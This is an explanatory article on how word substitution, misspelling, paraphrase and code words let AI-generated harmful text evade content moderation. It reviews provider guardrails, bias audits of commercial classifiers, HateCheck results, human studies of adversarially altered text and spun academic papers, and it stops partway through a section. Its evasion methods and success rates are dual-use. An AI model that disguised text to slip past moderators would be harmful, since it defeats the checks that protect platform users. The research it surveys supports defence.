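# Word Substitution in AI-Generated Text and Moderation That Judges Meaning

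## Where generated text is checked, and the case for judging meaning

Content moderation means finding messages that break an online service's rules and removing, hiding or labelling them. Large services receive far more messages than people can read, so software checks them first, and much of that software flags particular words. Word substitution is a way to evade these filters. Someone takes a finished text, often written by a large language model (a program such as ChatGPT that generates text on request), and uses separate software to replace individual words while leaving most of the text unchanged. The filter no longer flags the message, but readers still understand it.

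Surface moderation judges a text mainly by which words appear in it. Whole-text detection instead judges the meaning of the whole text, regardless of its wording. Whether it can succeed where surface moderation fails depends partly on who can see the text and what state the text is in when they see it.

### From the model to the reader

This example uses a film spoiler in place of harmful text. A film forum forbids its members to reveal endings. A member asks a chatbot for a post about a new film, and it writes, "The captain dies in the last scene." The provider, the company that runs the chatbot, may check this answer before the member sees it, but cannot see what happens to the sentence once the member copies it out of the chat window. A separate program changes "dies" to "perishes", and the member posts the new sentence. The forum then runs its own check on that sentence, without access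 to the original.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys the checks that providers run, which it calls guardrails. Some act on the user's request, some while the model is generating, and some on the finished answer. They may examine single words, a whole request or answer, or the entire conversation. In practice, providers combine several. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Trained staff then review flagged content in context because, as the company concedes, automated systems can detect a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance.

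The provider and the platform hold different evidence. A provider has the request, the conversation around it and the user's history, so it can run an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the prompt that produced it. A platform has the posting account, the thread and the replies. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that people running deceptive campaigns mostly came to the models midway, after setting up email and social media accounts and before releasing finished posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) accordingly urges AI companies to share what they learn with social media companies. Sharing should help with accounts and themes, but it helps less with the text itself, because an exact comparison with the original fails if a single word differs.

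OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which a group of accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to write short comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. A set of probably fake accounts then posted the comments on X. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts. In a related campaign about tariffs, X appears to have suspended a number of linked accounts independently of OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI does not report that anyone altered the comments before they were posted, so the case is evidence of two separate checkpoints, at OpenAI and at X, but not of word substitution. A provider may have little to go on in such cases, because a complaint about electricity bills is an ordinary opinion and the deception lay in who was posting it and under what pretence.

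A harmful text may get past the provider undisguised because the provider's check misses it, or because the platform forbids something that the provider allows, as with the film spoiler. There may also be no provider. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained model itself) and run it at home, where no company inspects the answers. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that within a year malicious users would run their models locally and providers' reports would no longer capture what they did. He was partly right. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a large Chinese operation that used locally run models. It also recounts how ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, which then seems to have gone ahead anyway.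 However, the operators in the June case were still using ChatGPT.

Even without a provider's check, a model can refuse requests because of its training. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) sent nine models the same 1,836 requests, many worded to defeat the models' safeguards. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced no hateful text, while Mistral-Instruct, another downloadable model, produced 1,253 hateful answers. A language model did most of the labelling, and in a sample it disagreed with human labels on about one text in eight. The platform's check may be the only one for text from a model like Mistral-Instruct.

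### What a check consists of

The simplest check is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that trigger a verdict whenever they appear. If the film forum puts "dies" on its blocklist, the software stops the original post but lets through a version that says "perishes". It also stops unrelated posts such as "My phone battery dies by noon."

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort texts into categories. It usually returns a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a text is to be hateful, and the operator picks the threshold score at which the service acts. A guard model is a separate model that scores a language model's prompts or answers for safety. Some guard models are ordinary classifiers, and others are language models that can apply a written policy. A classifier whose score depends mainly on a few words is surface moderation rather than whole-text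 detection, even though it takes in the whole text.

Many systems also rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together. The two sentences about the captain share most of their words and nearly all of their meaning, so their embeddings should be close together. But texts with different meanings can also have similar embeddings. The embedding of "The captain survives the last scene" may lie close by as well, though the forum would want to treat that sentence as a spoiler for a different reason.

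A false negative is a harmful text that a check lets through, and a false positive is a harmless text that it flags. Moving the threshold for flagging reduces one error but increases the other. Becker and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give the best overall balance on their data, but such a threshold can evidently work very badly for one group of people. At that setting, Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for abuse, correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. The detectors misread sentences like one that began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." The researchers suspected that their thresholds caused the problem, because it disappeared when they went back to the original study's results.

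Thresholds can also distort a test of evasion. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the study Becker and colleagues were repeating, collected 7,838 machine-written texts and had people label them as hateful or not. The best of eight detectors labeled the unaltered texts correctly about 87% of the time. The researchers then used software to alter hateful texts, and the most effective method got about 97% of them past detection. Becker and colleagues found that, for one detector, the threshold for choosing these texts was lower than the threshold for judging them afterwards, so 6 of the 120 counted as evasions before they were altered. With a fairer sample, the success rates fell by about six percentage points on average. Changing words still worked better than changing letters, and even the weakest method got about two thirds of the fairer sample past OpenAI's newer moderation model.

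In these experiments, one model writes the text, separate software alters it, and a detector checks the result, which comes close to the full path from model to platform. The experiments are relevant to both AI companies and online communities because, as Shen and colleagues point out, the companies clean training data and test their models with the same kinds of detector that the communities use to screen posts. Some of these detectors are commercial moderation services.

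### Kinds of alteration

Word substitution is one of several ways to change a message's appearance, and a defense against one may not work against another.

| Kind of change | The spoiler afterwards | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | The captain perishes in the last scene. | Ordinary vocabulary, or knowledge of a code word |
| Misspelling | The captain dyes in the last scene. | Tolerance for odd spelling |
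| Full paraphrase | When the credits roll, the ship has lost its captain for good. | Ordinary reading |
| Translation | Le capitaine meurt dans la dernière scène. | French |
| Encryption | A string of characters with no visible sense | The key |
| Writing in code from the start | The captain takes up gardening in the last scene. | The group's private convention |

Misspelling changes a word's form but keeps the word, so software that restores standard spelling can often undo it without understanding the meaning. Word substitution uses a different word, which may be a plain synonym or a code word. A code word is an ordinary or invented word that a group uses in place of another so that outsiders or filters miss the reference. Synonyms can be looked up in a dictionary, but someone unfamiliar with the fans who use "takes up gardening" to mean "dies" would not recognize that meaning from the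 phrase itself.

The "perishes" version is technically a paraphrase, since it says the same thing as the original in different words. But unlike a full paraphrase, word substitution keeps the sentence's structure, which can contain evidence of the replacement. Full paraphrase also seems to lose more of the original meaning. When Becker and colleagues had a language model rewrite hateful texts and examined ten that had got past Perspective, five no longer concerned the same group of people and four were no longer hateful. They attributed this to the rewriting model's safety training.

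Translation keeps the meaning, so the difficulty is mostly whether the detector works in the new language. Encryption is harder in principle. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved in *LLM Censorship* that no check on an output alone can determine what it means to a recipient who may hold a key that the checker lacks. A model that writes in code from the start poses some of the same difficulty, and it also leaves no plain original, so the provider has to check the same coded text as the platform. Word substitution starts from a plain version, even if the platform never sees it.

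### The argument for judging meaning

The case for whole-text detection against word substitution runs as follows.

1. Altered text does its intended harm only if readers can still recover the meaning.
2. A detector can have what those readers use to recover it.
3. The detector can judge the recovered meaning against a rule.
4. It gives the same verdict however that meaning is worded.
5. It does so with tolerably few false alarms.

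Therefore whole-text detection can catch what word substitution hides.

The first premise is mostly conceptual. A threat can't frighten people who don't understand it, and a rumour that people can't follow won't spread. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a paper on inputs that people design to make machine-learning systems err, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this kind of constraint content preservation, meaning that the evader can change anything except the content. Their example is a pirated broadcast of a boxing match. The pirate can crop the picture crudely because viewers want to see the fight and will put up with it. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person has less freedom, because neutral onlookers must recognise the victim without trying. The same difference applies to text. Members of a group will work to understand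 a code they share, but a message meant to frighten or persuade strangers has to be plain to them.

There is little evidence on how much meaning survives in practice. Becker and colleagues checked altered texts by hand in batches of ten and found that, full paraphrases aside, 70 to 100% remained as hateful as before. When the hatefulness changed, it was usually because the software had replaced the word naming the targeted group. A detector that lets such a text pass may well be right, and counting it as a miss overstates how often altered texts evade detection. The share of altered texts that ordinary readers would understand could be lower than these figures suggest, because readers on a platform have no original to compare them with.

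Under this premise, text must be understandable to do harm, but understandable text is not always harmful. Plenty of it does no harm because hardly anyone sees it. OpenAI's February 2026 account describes a single batch of posts in which some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. Some harms, such as flooding a discussion with gibberish, don't depend on readers understanding the text, but limiting how often an account may post deals with those better than judging meaning does.

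The remaining four premises are empirical, and each could be true of one detector and false of another. The second depends on what "those readers use". They need only ordinary English to understand a synonym, but to understand a code word they may rely on last week's posts in a closed group, which the platform might not have. A detector without that knowledge would take the captain's gardening literally, and nothing later in the argument can correct the mistake.

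After a detector recovers a post's meaning, it must still apply the forum's rule. It might work out that the captain dies but fail to determine whether the rule covers a film from 1950, or a post that quotes a spoiler to complain about it. The third premise concerns this step.

The fourth requires more than good average accuracy, because the person posting chooses the wording. Suppose a message has twenty natural wordings and a detector catches nineteen of them. It scores 95% on a test that samples wordings at random, but it misses every post from someone who always uses the twentieth. Even a detector that interprets and judges most texts correctly can therefore be easy to evade.

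Without the fifth premise, the other requirements are too easy to meet. A detector that flags every message on the forum catches every spoiler and gives the same verdict however the spoiler is worded, but it also flags every harmless post. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to flagged posts. A service that sends them to a human reviewer can tolerate more false alarms than one that deletes them automatically.

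The conclusion depends on all five steps because a failure at any of them either lets harmful text through or removes harmless text. Moderate weaknesses also compound. If a detector had a 90% chance each of recovering the hidden meaning, applying the rule correctly, and keeping its verdict across wordings, it would catch about 73% of altered texts, assuming independent errors. These figures are invented for illustration, and real errors probably cluster, since texts that are hard to decode are likely to be hard to judge as well.

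## How moderation comes to depend on individual words

A blocklist depends on individual words by design. A trained classifier can come to depend on them in much the same way, even though nobody specifies which words are bad. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores match the labels on the example texts as closely as possible. If a word occurs mostly in texts labeled harmful, putting weight on that word improves the match, regardless of how the word is used in a given sentence.

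### One word, two kinds of error

Suppose a forum forbids insults and trains a classifier that checks only whether "idiot" appears in a post. The score is σ(−2 + 3x), where x is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A post with the word scores σ(1), about 0.73, and every other post scores σ(−2), about 0.12. Training would produce these weights if 73% of the labelled posts containing "idiot" were insults and 12% of the rest were. The forum flags any post that scores above 0.5.

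| Post | Insult? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | Yes | 0.73 | Correct flag |
| He called me an idiot | No | 0.73 | False positive |
| You have the brains of a teaspoon | Yes | 0.12 | False negative |

Both mistakes happen because the score depends on only one word. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the forum flags nothing with a threshold above 0.73 and everything with one below 0.12, including "Good morning". Word substitution is very easy here too, since "You are a dunce" means the same and scores 0.12.

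Real classifiers have millions of weights and can account for word order, so they could learn that "he called me" turns an insult into a report of one, if their training data contain enough such sentences. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) examined HateXplain, a public collection of labelled posts, and selected the sentences containing ordinary terms for minority groups, such as "women" or "muslim". Of these sentences, 85% were labelled as hate, and the share was 97% for terms referring to Muslims. A one-word classifier trained on them would give a score of 0.97 to a dinner invitation that mentioned a Muslim friend. Companies disclose little about the training data for their commercial services, so it is unclear how closely those data resemble HateXplain.

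### Testing one function at a time

Ordinary testing tends to hide the problem. Developers usually measure accuracy on a held-back part of the dataset, which has the same skew, so a classifier that relies on a few words still does well. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) instead borrowed a method from software engineering, where testers check each function of a program separately. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, and chose 29 functions with 3,728 short test sentences. Eighteen functions cover ways of expressing hate, and the other eleven cover harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants".

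Some of the harmless sentences are counter-speech, replies that oppose hate and often quote it. Others contain reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves without hostility. The table pairs four harmless functions with similar hateful ones and gives the accuracy of Perspective, which the researchers tested in December 2020.

| Hateful sentences | Correct | Harmless counterpart | Correct |
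|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with swearing | 100% | Harmless swearing | 98% |
| Hate with a slur | 66% | Reclaimed slur | 28% |
| Dehumanising description | 99% | Counter-speech that quotes hate | 16% |
| Threat phrased as a general statement | 100% | Negated hate ("We shouldn't let immigrants suffer") | 4% |

A detector that could not tell the two sides of a row apart would give them the same verdict, and its two accuracies would add up to roughly 100%. A perfect detector would reach 200%. Perspective reached 198% for swearing, so it did more there than react to rude words. The sums in the other rows are between 94% and 114%. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the detectors follow keyword rules to some extent, such as treating slurs as hateful.

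SiftNinja, another commercial service, behaved even more like a blocklist. It caught only 9% of the hateful sentences overall but half of those containing slurs, and it flagged more than 80% of the reclaimed slurs.

The most direct evidence that training data cause this comes from two identically designed copies of BERT, a Google language model, which the researchers trained on different collections of tweets. One copy correctly passed 21% of neutral sentences that named a group, and the other passed 59%. Of 19 sentences containing one reclaimed slur, one copy got 17 right and the other got none right.

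Researchers wrote HateCheck's sentences for testing, and they average about nine words. A good result on one of the tests shows only that a detector lacks that particular weakness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended most of the tests to ten languages, leaving out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran the English tests on three general-purpose language models without giving them examples first. Llama-3, the best known of the three, handled odd spelling well, with error rates below 8% on every spelling test. But it misjudged 94% of the counter-speech that quotes hate, and the other two misjudged 77% and 85%. All three models are now old, but the results suggest that a more capable model may recover a disguised word without being any better at recognizing how the word is being used.

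### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024, using four collections of labelled text. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotype, sarcasm or insinuation, without slurs and often without naming the group. ToxiGen is partly machine-written. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, in per cent.

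| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
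| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

Every service missed more on both implicit collections than on either explicit one. The 33.2% for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake, because the audit also reports 70.3% accuracy on that test, which would imply about 54% on data split evenly between hateful and harmless texts.

Some of these errors come from the threshold for flagging a text rather than from its words. The audit also reports the AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 83%, so it ranked the texts fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many of the hateful texts it missed. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 52%, barely above the 50% expected from chance, so no threshold would separate hateful texts from harmless ones well.

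To measure how much moderation services rely on group terms, the researchers replaced the term for a minority with one for the corresponding majority and kept the rest of the sentence the same. They used 34 pairs of terms in 25,738 sentence pairs built from templates and 9,190 built from HateXplain. Averaged over the services, for example, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The minority term can also score lower, as "Being Asian is fun" did at 0.21, compared with 0.33 for "White". Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every sample and at every service, and the word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average. OpenAI's service seemed the least affected.

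The invented classifier helps to explain why the swaps mattered more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. Adding 3 to a sum of −2 raises the score from 0.12 to 0.73. If other words had already brought the sum to 2, adding 3 would raise the score only from 0.88 to 0.99. A weight on a group's name therefore mainly affects people who mention the group innocently.

The audit's other method, SHAP, estimates how much each word contributed to a score by hiding words in many combinations and recording how the score changes. By this measure, words like "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among the main causes of the services' false positives. For Google, 26 of the 50 most influential groups of words were identity terms. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" made the services more likely to miss hateful texts.

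Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of each service's false negatives, and another 8% to 15% referred to the target group by an unusual name or a paraphrase. These unusual names and paraphrases are the closest to word substitution, since they keep the hateful claim and replace only the group's familiar name. Among the false positives, 6% to 27% were neutral mentions of a group and 6% to 9% were counter-speech. Reclaimed slurs accounted for up to 10%, but there were none in the samples from Google or Perspective. HateCheck is better evidence of how often a service flags counter-speech, because these figures are only shares of errors.

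The two readers also consulted the SHAP results while sorting the errors, so the sorting is less independent than it looks. They thought some of the supposed errors were mistakes in the original labels, including 13% of Perspective's false positives, which they judged to be hateful. The methods don't always agree, either. Google's service had serious trouble with false positives, but swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" changed its scores less than Hartmann and colleagues expected, and they suspect related words were responsible.

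The audit compares groups mainly by AUC. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service scored between 82% and 93% for all eight groups, while Microsoft's fell to 49% for texts about LGBTQIA+ people and Google's to 41% for texts about disabled people. Google's false positive rate was as high as 99%. Its service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Most services missed hate against disabled people especially often, and Microsoft's also missed a lot of hate against Asian and Latino people.

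These findings describe particular versions of the moderation systems. OpenAI's was text-moderation-001, dated March 2023, and Google's was version 2 of its interface, running on the PaLM 2 language model and dated August 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, gave version numbers for their interfaces but not for their models, so outsiders can't tell whether a later test used the same models.

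### Later tests

The closest thing to an independent replication tested a different product. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, which filters live chat on the streaming site Twitch, by posting messages in streams that only they could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of hateful messages, and only 6.8% of those in two collections of implicit hate. When the researchers added slurs to messages that had got through, AutoMod removed all of them. This is stronger evidence than a table of error rates because the messages were already hateful and only the slurs were new. AutoMod also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely". The researchers call their observations almost identical to those of the five-service audit, but their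 study can't confirm the audit's figures.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested OpenAI's newer moderation model alongside Perspective and five other systems. They combined 125 group names with the same hateful phrases, so that only the group differed. The OpenAI model's average score was 0.81 when the target was "Christians" and 0.42 when it was "woke people". The group's name still affects the score, but that isn't necessarily a fault. Many rules against hate speech protect religion but not political opinion, and a detector applying such a rule correctly would treat the two sentences differently. That doesn't justify a higher score for "Being Muslim is fun", which isn't hateful.

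Test collections also contain far more hate than a real feed does. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, based on 540,000 human-labelled tweets representing a full day on Twitter in September 2022. No threshold let Perspective or the other classifiers tested catch most of the hate without flagging a lot of harmless posts. Many of the false alarms were rude tweets that attacked no protected group, and others quoted or mentioned hate, as would be expected from HateCheck. But GPT-5.1, a large general-purpose model, also had to flag far too many posts to catch most of the hate. Human labellers agreed only moderately about borderline tweets, so better handling of words would probably not remove all of these errors. The classifiers were still useful for deciding which tweets people should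 read first, since about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, citing advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement.

Researchers have relied heavily on Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. In 83 of them, Perspective was being tested. In another 140, researchers used it as a measuring tool to study online debate, to remove toxic text from language models' training data, or to grade what those models wrote. They often knew its faults. For example, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) scores all its machine-written texts with Perspective, but notes that it may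 be biased against African American English and is imperfect at detecting implicit toxicity.

The measurements were already unreliable before the announcement, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing language models, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%, and the order of 37 models in a well-known ranking changed. Using Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the model can also hide Perspective's errors. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless posts that mention gay people, filtering removes those posts from the training data, and grading won't reveal the loss. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the service was never fit for the role it acquired. They add that its faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published more than its competitors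 did, so the volume of criticism doesn't mean it is the worst of them.

The researchers don't think any existing classifier can replace Perspective. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Llama Guard, a guard model, uses a definition of harm set by whoever writes its prompt, and guard models can also be sensitive to paraphrase. For new work, the researchers recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers calibrated for the task. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections, so that others can check old results and compare new systems with them. The archive will be of limited use for research on word substitution, because an evasion test needs scores for both the original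 and the altered text, and nobody will be able to get new scores from Perspective after December.

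## What automatic word replacement keeps and what traces it leaves

The case for judging meaning starts from the premise that altered text does its intended harm only if readers can still work out what it means. Someone who changes a few words by hand can check this by rereading the result, but software that changes thousands of words has no such check and often damages the message it is supposed to disguise. This damage limits the harm the text can do and leaves oddities that a detector can look for.

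### How to tell whether meaning survives

One can check whether an altered text still means the same as the original by comparing their embeddings, testing whether each follows from the other, or asking people. These tests often give different results.

Comparing embeddings takes the least computation of the ways to check whether a replacement kept the meaning. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences, and the usual measure of their similarity is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. But embeddings largely reflect the contexts in which words appear, so opposites can score as similar because they appear in much the same contexts. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with Shakespeare's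 "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" reverses the compliment but leaves nearly everything else in place. Negation causes similar trouble. Wahle's *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025) contains the example "Do not postpone what you seek to do". Deleting "not" reverses the advice but keeps seven of the eight words.

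Some developers use embeddings adjusted to push synonyms together and antonyms apart. This helps only if the similarity threshold for replacements is strict enough. One program that used such embeddings changed a review's praise for a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The second test is entailment in both directions. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so two texts that entail each other are true in the same circumstances. The test handles opposites and negation well, since "The captain survives" can't follow from "The captain dies". But it is too strict about words that are slightly broader or narrower. "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but not the reverse, because the dog could be a poodle. Wahle still treats the two sentences as roughly equivalent in many settings, since listeners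 usually know which dog the speaker means. A program that replaced "chihuahua" with "dog" would therefore fail the test even though the change wouldn't confuse anyone.

An entailment test can also be too lenient. A slur and the neutral name for the same group may make a sentence true in the same circumstances, but only the slur is an insult. Many harmful messages are commands or taunts, which are neither true nor false, so the test doesn't apply to them directly.

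Technical terms are difficult for both tests. "Enormous information" looks like a fair substitute for "big data" word by word, and a model trained on general English may accept it, but a computer scientist wouldn't because "big data" is the fixed name of a field.

That leaves human readers, the natural judges of what readers can recover, but their answers depend on the question. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences "similar" just because they differ in only a few words. They recommend asking people how strongly they agree that the changes preserve the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and accepting an alteration only if the average is at least 4.

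Readers also need to know the subject to recognize replaced terms. In *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*, Clausse, Badalova and colleagues (2025) at first assumed that either "civil war" or "internal war" was a mangled version of the other, but both are genuine terms in social science.

### What readers make of altered text

Morris and colleagues tested two well-known research programs that replace words in a review with supposed synonyms until a classifier's label switches between positive and negative. People who read film and business reviews before and after the changes rated how well the meaning was preserved. The average scores were 3.28 out of 5 for one program and 2.70 for the other. Other judges saw a shuffled mix of real and altered sentences and correctly identified which kind they were reading 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

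The researchers then tightened the first program's rules. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a replacement word and the original from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. Readers now agreed on average that the altered sentences kept the original meaning, and judges could spot them only 59% of the time. But the program's success rate at fooling the classifier on short film reviews fell from 87% to 11%.

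Most of that drop came from the stricter rule about single words. Removing that rule alone brought the success rate back up to 53%, whereas removing the grammar checker made almost no difference. So much of the original program's success came from replacing words with ones that weren't synonyms. In some of its supposed evasions, the replacements had probably changed the review's meaning, and the classifier's label had changed to match.

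*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a test in which readers judged the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. Their judgement stayed the same 85% of the time for ordinary sentences and 71% of the time for sentences selected because the swap changed the classifier's prediction. Searching for swaps that fool a classifier therefore also seems to pick out swaps that change the meaning.

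Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, in which 378 adults judged more than 3,000 film and service reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine programs. Participants first saw texts one at a time and judged whether each was positive or negative, how clear it was, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

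| Readers' judgement | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the expected label, positive or negative | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Thought a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Clarity, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that readers put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. Since the same readers mislabelled 11% of the untouched texts, the alterations account for about 17 percentage points of that. When participants saw both versions together, they gave the altered one only 2.11 out of 4 for keeping the original meaning. A text can evidently lose much of its meaning and still be recognisable as a complaint.

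With four of the nine programs, readers chose the expected label 84% to 88% of the time, about as often as for the originals. With two others they did so only 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Those two choose replacements with a masked language model, which is trained to predict a hidden word from the words around it. Both "superb" and "awful" fit in "The food was ___", so such a model can pick a replacement that reverses the meaning.

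Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude from these results that such alterations are impractical wherever people read the text. That seems too strong for content moderation. Participants had been told what computer-altered text was and asked to look for it, which isn't how people read a forum. Suspicion also matters more for some messages than for others. Awkward wording may make a phishing email fail, because the victim has to trust the sender, but an insult can still hurt if it is awkwardly worded. The alterations that keep the meaning best are also the hardest for readers to notice. Readers suspected only 26% of the altered texts that they found very clear, which is not far above the rate for untouched texts.

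The reviews were also in English and at most 50 words long. Hateful text may survive alteration better than a film review, because a hateful post often makes its point several times while a review's verdict may depend on one adjective. In the small hand checks by Becker and colleagues, most altered texts stayed hateful. Overall, the studies support the first premise, since the programs lost most of their success once they had to preserve meaning.

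### Paraphrase that softens the original

A person could also ask a language model to rewrite the whole text instead of swapping single words. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, tested what this does to offensive language. They took 23,347 sentences containing slurs, insults and other sensitive expressions from a large collection of web pages. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, to paraphrase each sentence three times, without telling it to tone down the language. The model refused outright in only 232 of about 70,000 cases.

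Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases, without knowing which were which, into four categories: formal or polite, informal, derogatory, and taboo. Only 16% of the taboo sentences were still taboo after paraphrasing, and 52% had become informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 38% stayed derogatory and 59% moved to one of the two milder categories. Polite sentences mostly stayed polite, so the changes were not random. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to training that teaches models to avoid harmful language.

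Such a model sometimes removes the harm along with the wording. One sentence in the collection was a question about HIV that began with a slur for a gay man, and in one paraphrase the model addressed him as "individual" instead. The slur was the only insult, so nothing offensive remained. But the categories describe how a sentence is worded, and a demeaning claim about a group can be perfectly formal. If the model turned a crude claim of that kind into a polite one, the linguists might well move it to a milder category, even though the people it targets would find it just as hateful. Surface moderation would then be more likely to miss it.

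The experiment can't show how often each outcome occurs. It covers only one model, and the softening probably depends on how developers trained the model, so one with weaker safety training may behave differently. Even the best of twelve programs for sorting the sentences chose the same category as the experts only 55% of the time.

### Papers rewritten by software

The best-documented real-world use of word substitution is academic plagiarism. Plagiarism checkers look for passages that match existing documents. To avoid a match, some people run copied text through an article spinner, a program that replaces words with synonyms and sometimes changes sentence structure. Operators of fraudulent websites use the same programs to stop search engines from recognising their pages as duplicates.

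Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, noticed the results of automatic word replacement while reading recent papers, mostly in computer science. "Artificial intelligence" had become "counterfeit consciousness", "signal to noise" had become "flag to clamor", and "cloud computing" had become "haze figuring". They called these substitutes for standard terms "tortured phrases". Each word in them is a possible synonym for the word it replaced, but a standard term has its meaning only as a whole phrase. For example, no expert would call naïve Bayes, a simple statistical method, "credulous Bayes".

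When Cabanac and colleagues searched an academic database for 30 such phrases in May 2021, Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matching articles. The journal's median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. Hasty reviewing would explain how the phrases got into print, though not where they came from. The researchers found free text-rewriting websites that produce similar phrases, and they believe some authors used such text to pad their papers. They had no definitive proof, and they also considered misuse of translation software and text generators.

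Many of these papers probably come from paper mills, companies that sell fake research to people who need publications. Paper mills can sell nonsense because their customers want an entry on a publication list, whether or not anyone understands the paper. The first premise applies here in an unusual way, because a spun paper conveys little of its contents but can still mislead readers who cite it without reading closely, and it gives its buyer an undeserved publication.

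### An experiment with two spinners

In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021) spun paragraphs from Wikipedia, research preprints and theses by students who were learning English, so that they could compare each result with its original. They used two commercial spinners, SpinBot and SpinnerChief, and set SpinnerChief to try to change either every fourth word or every second word.

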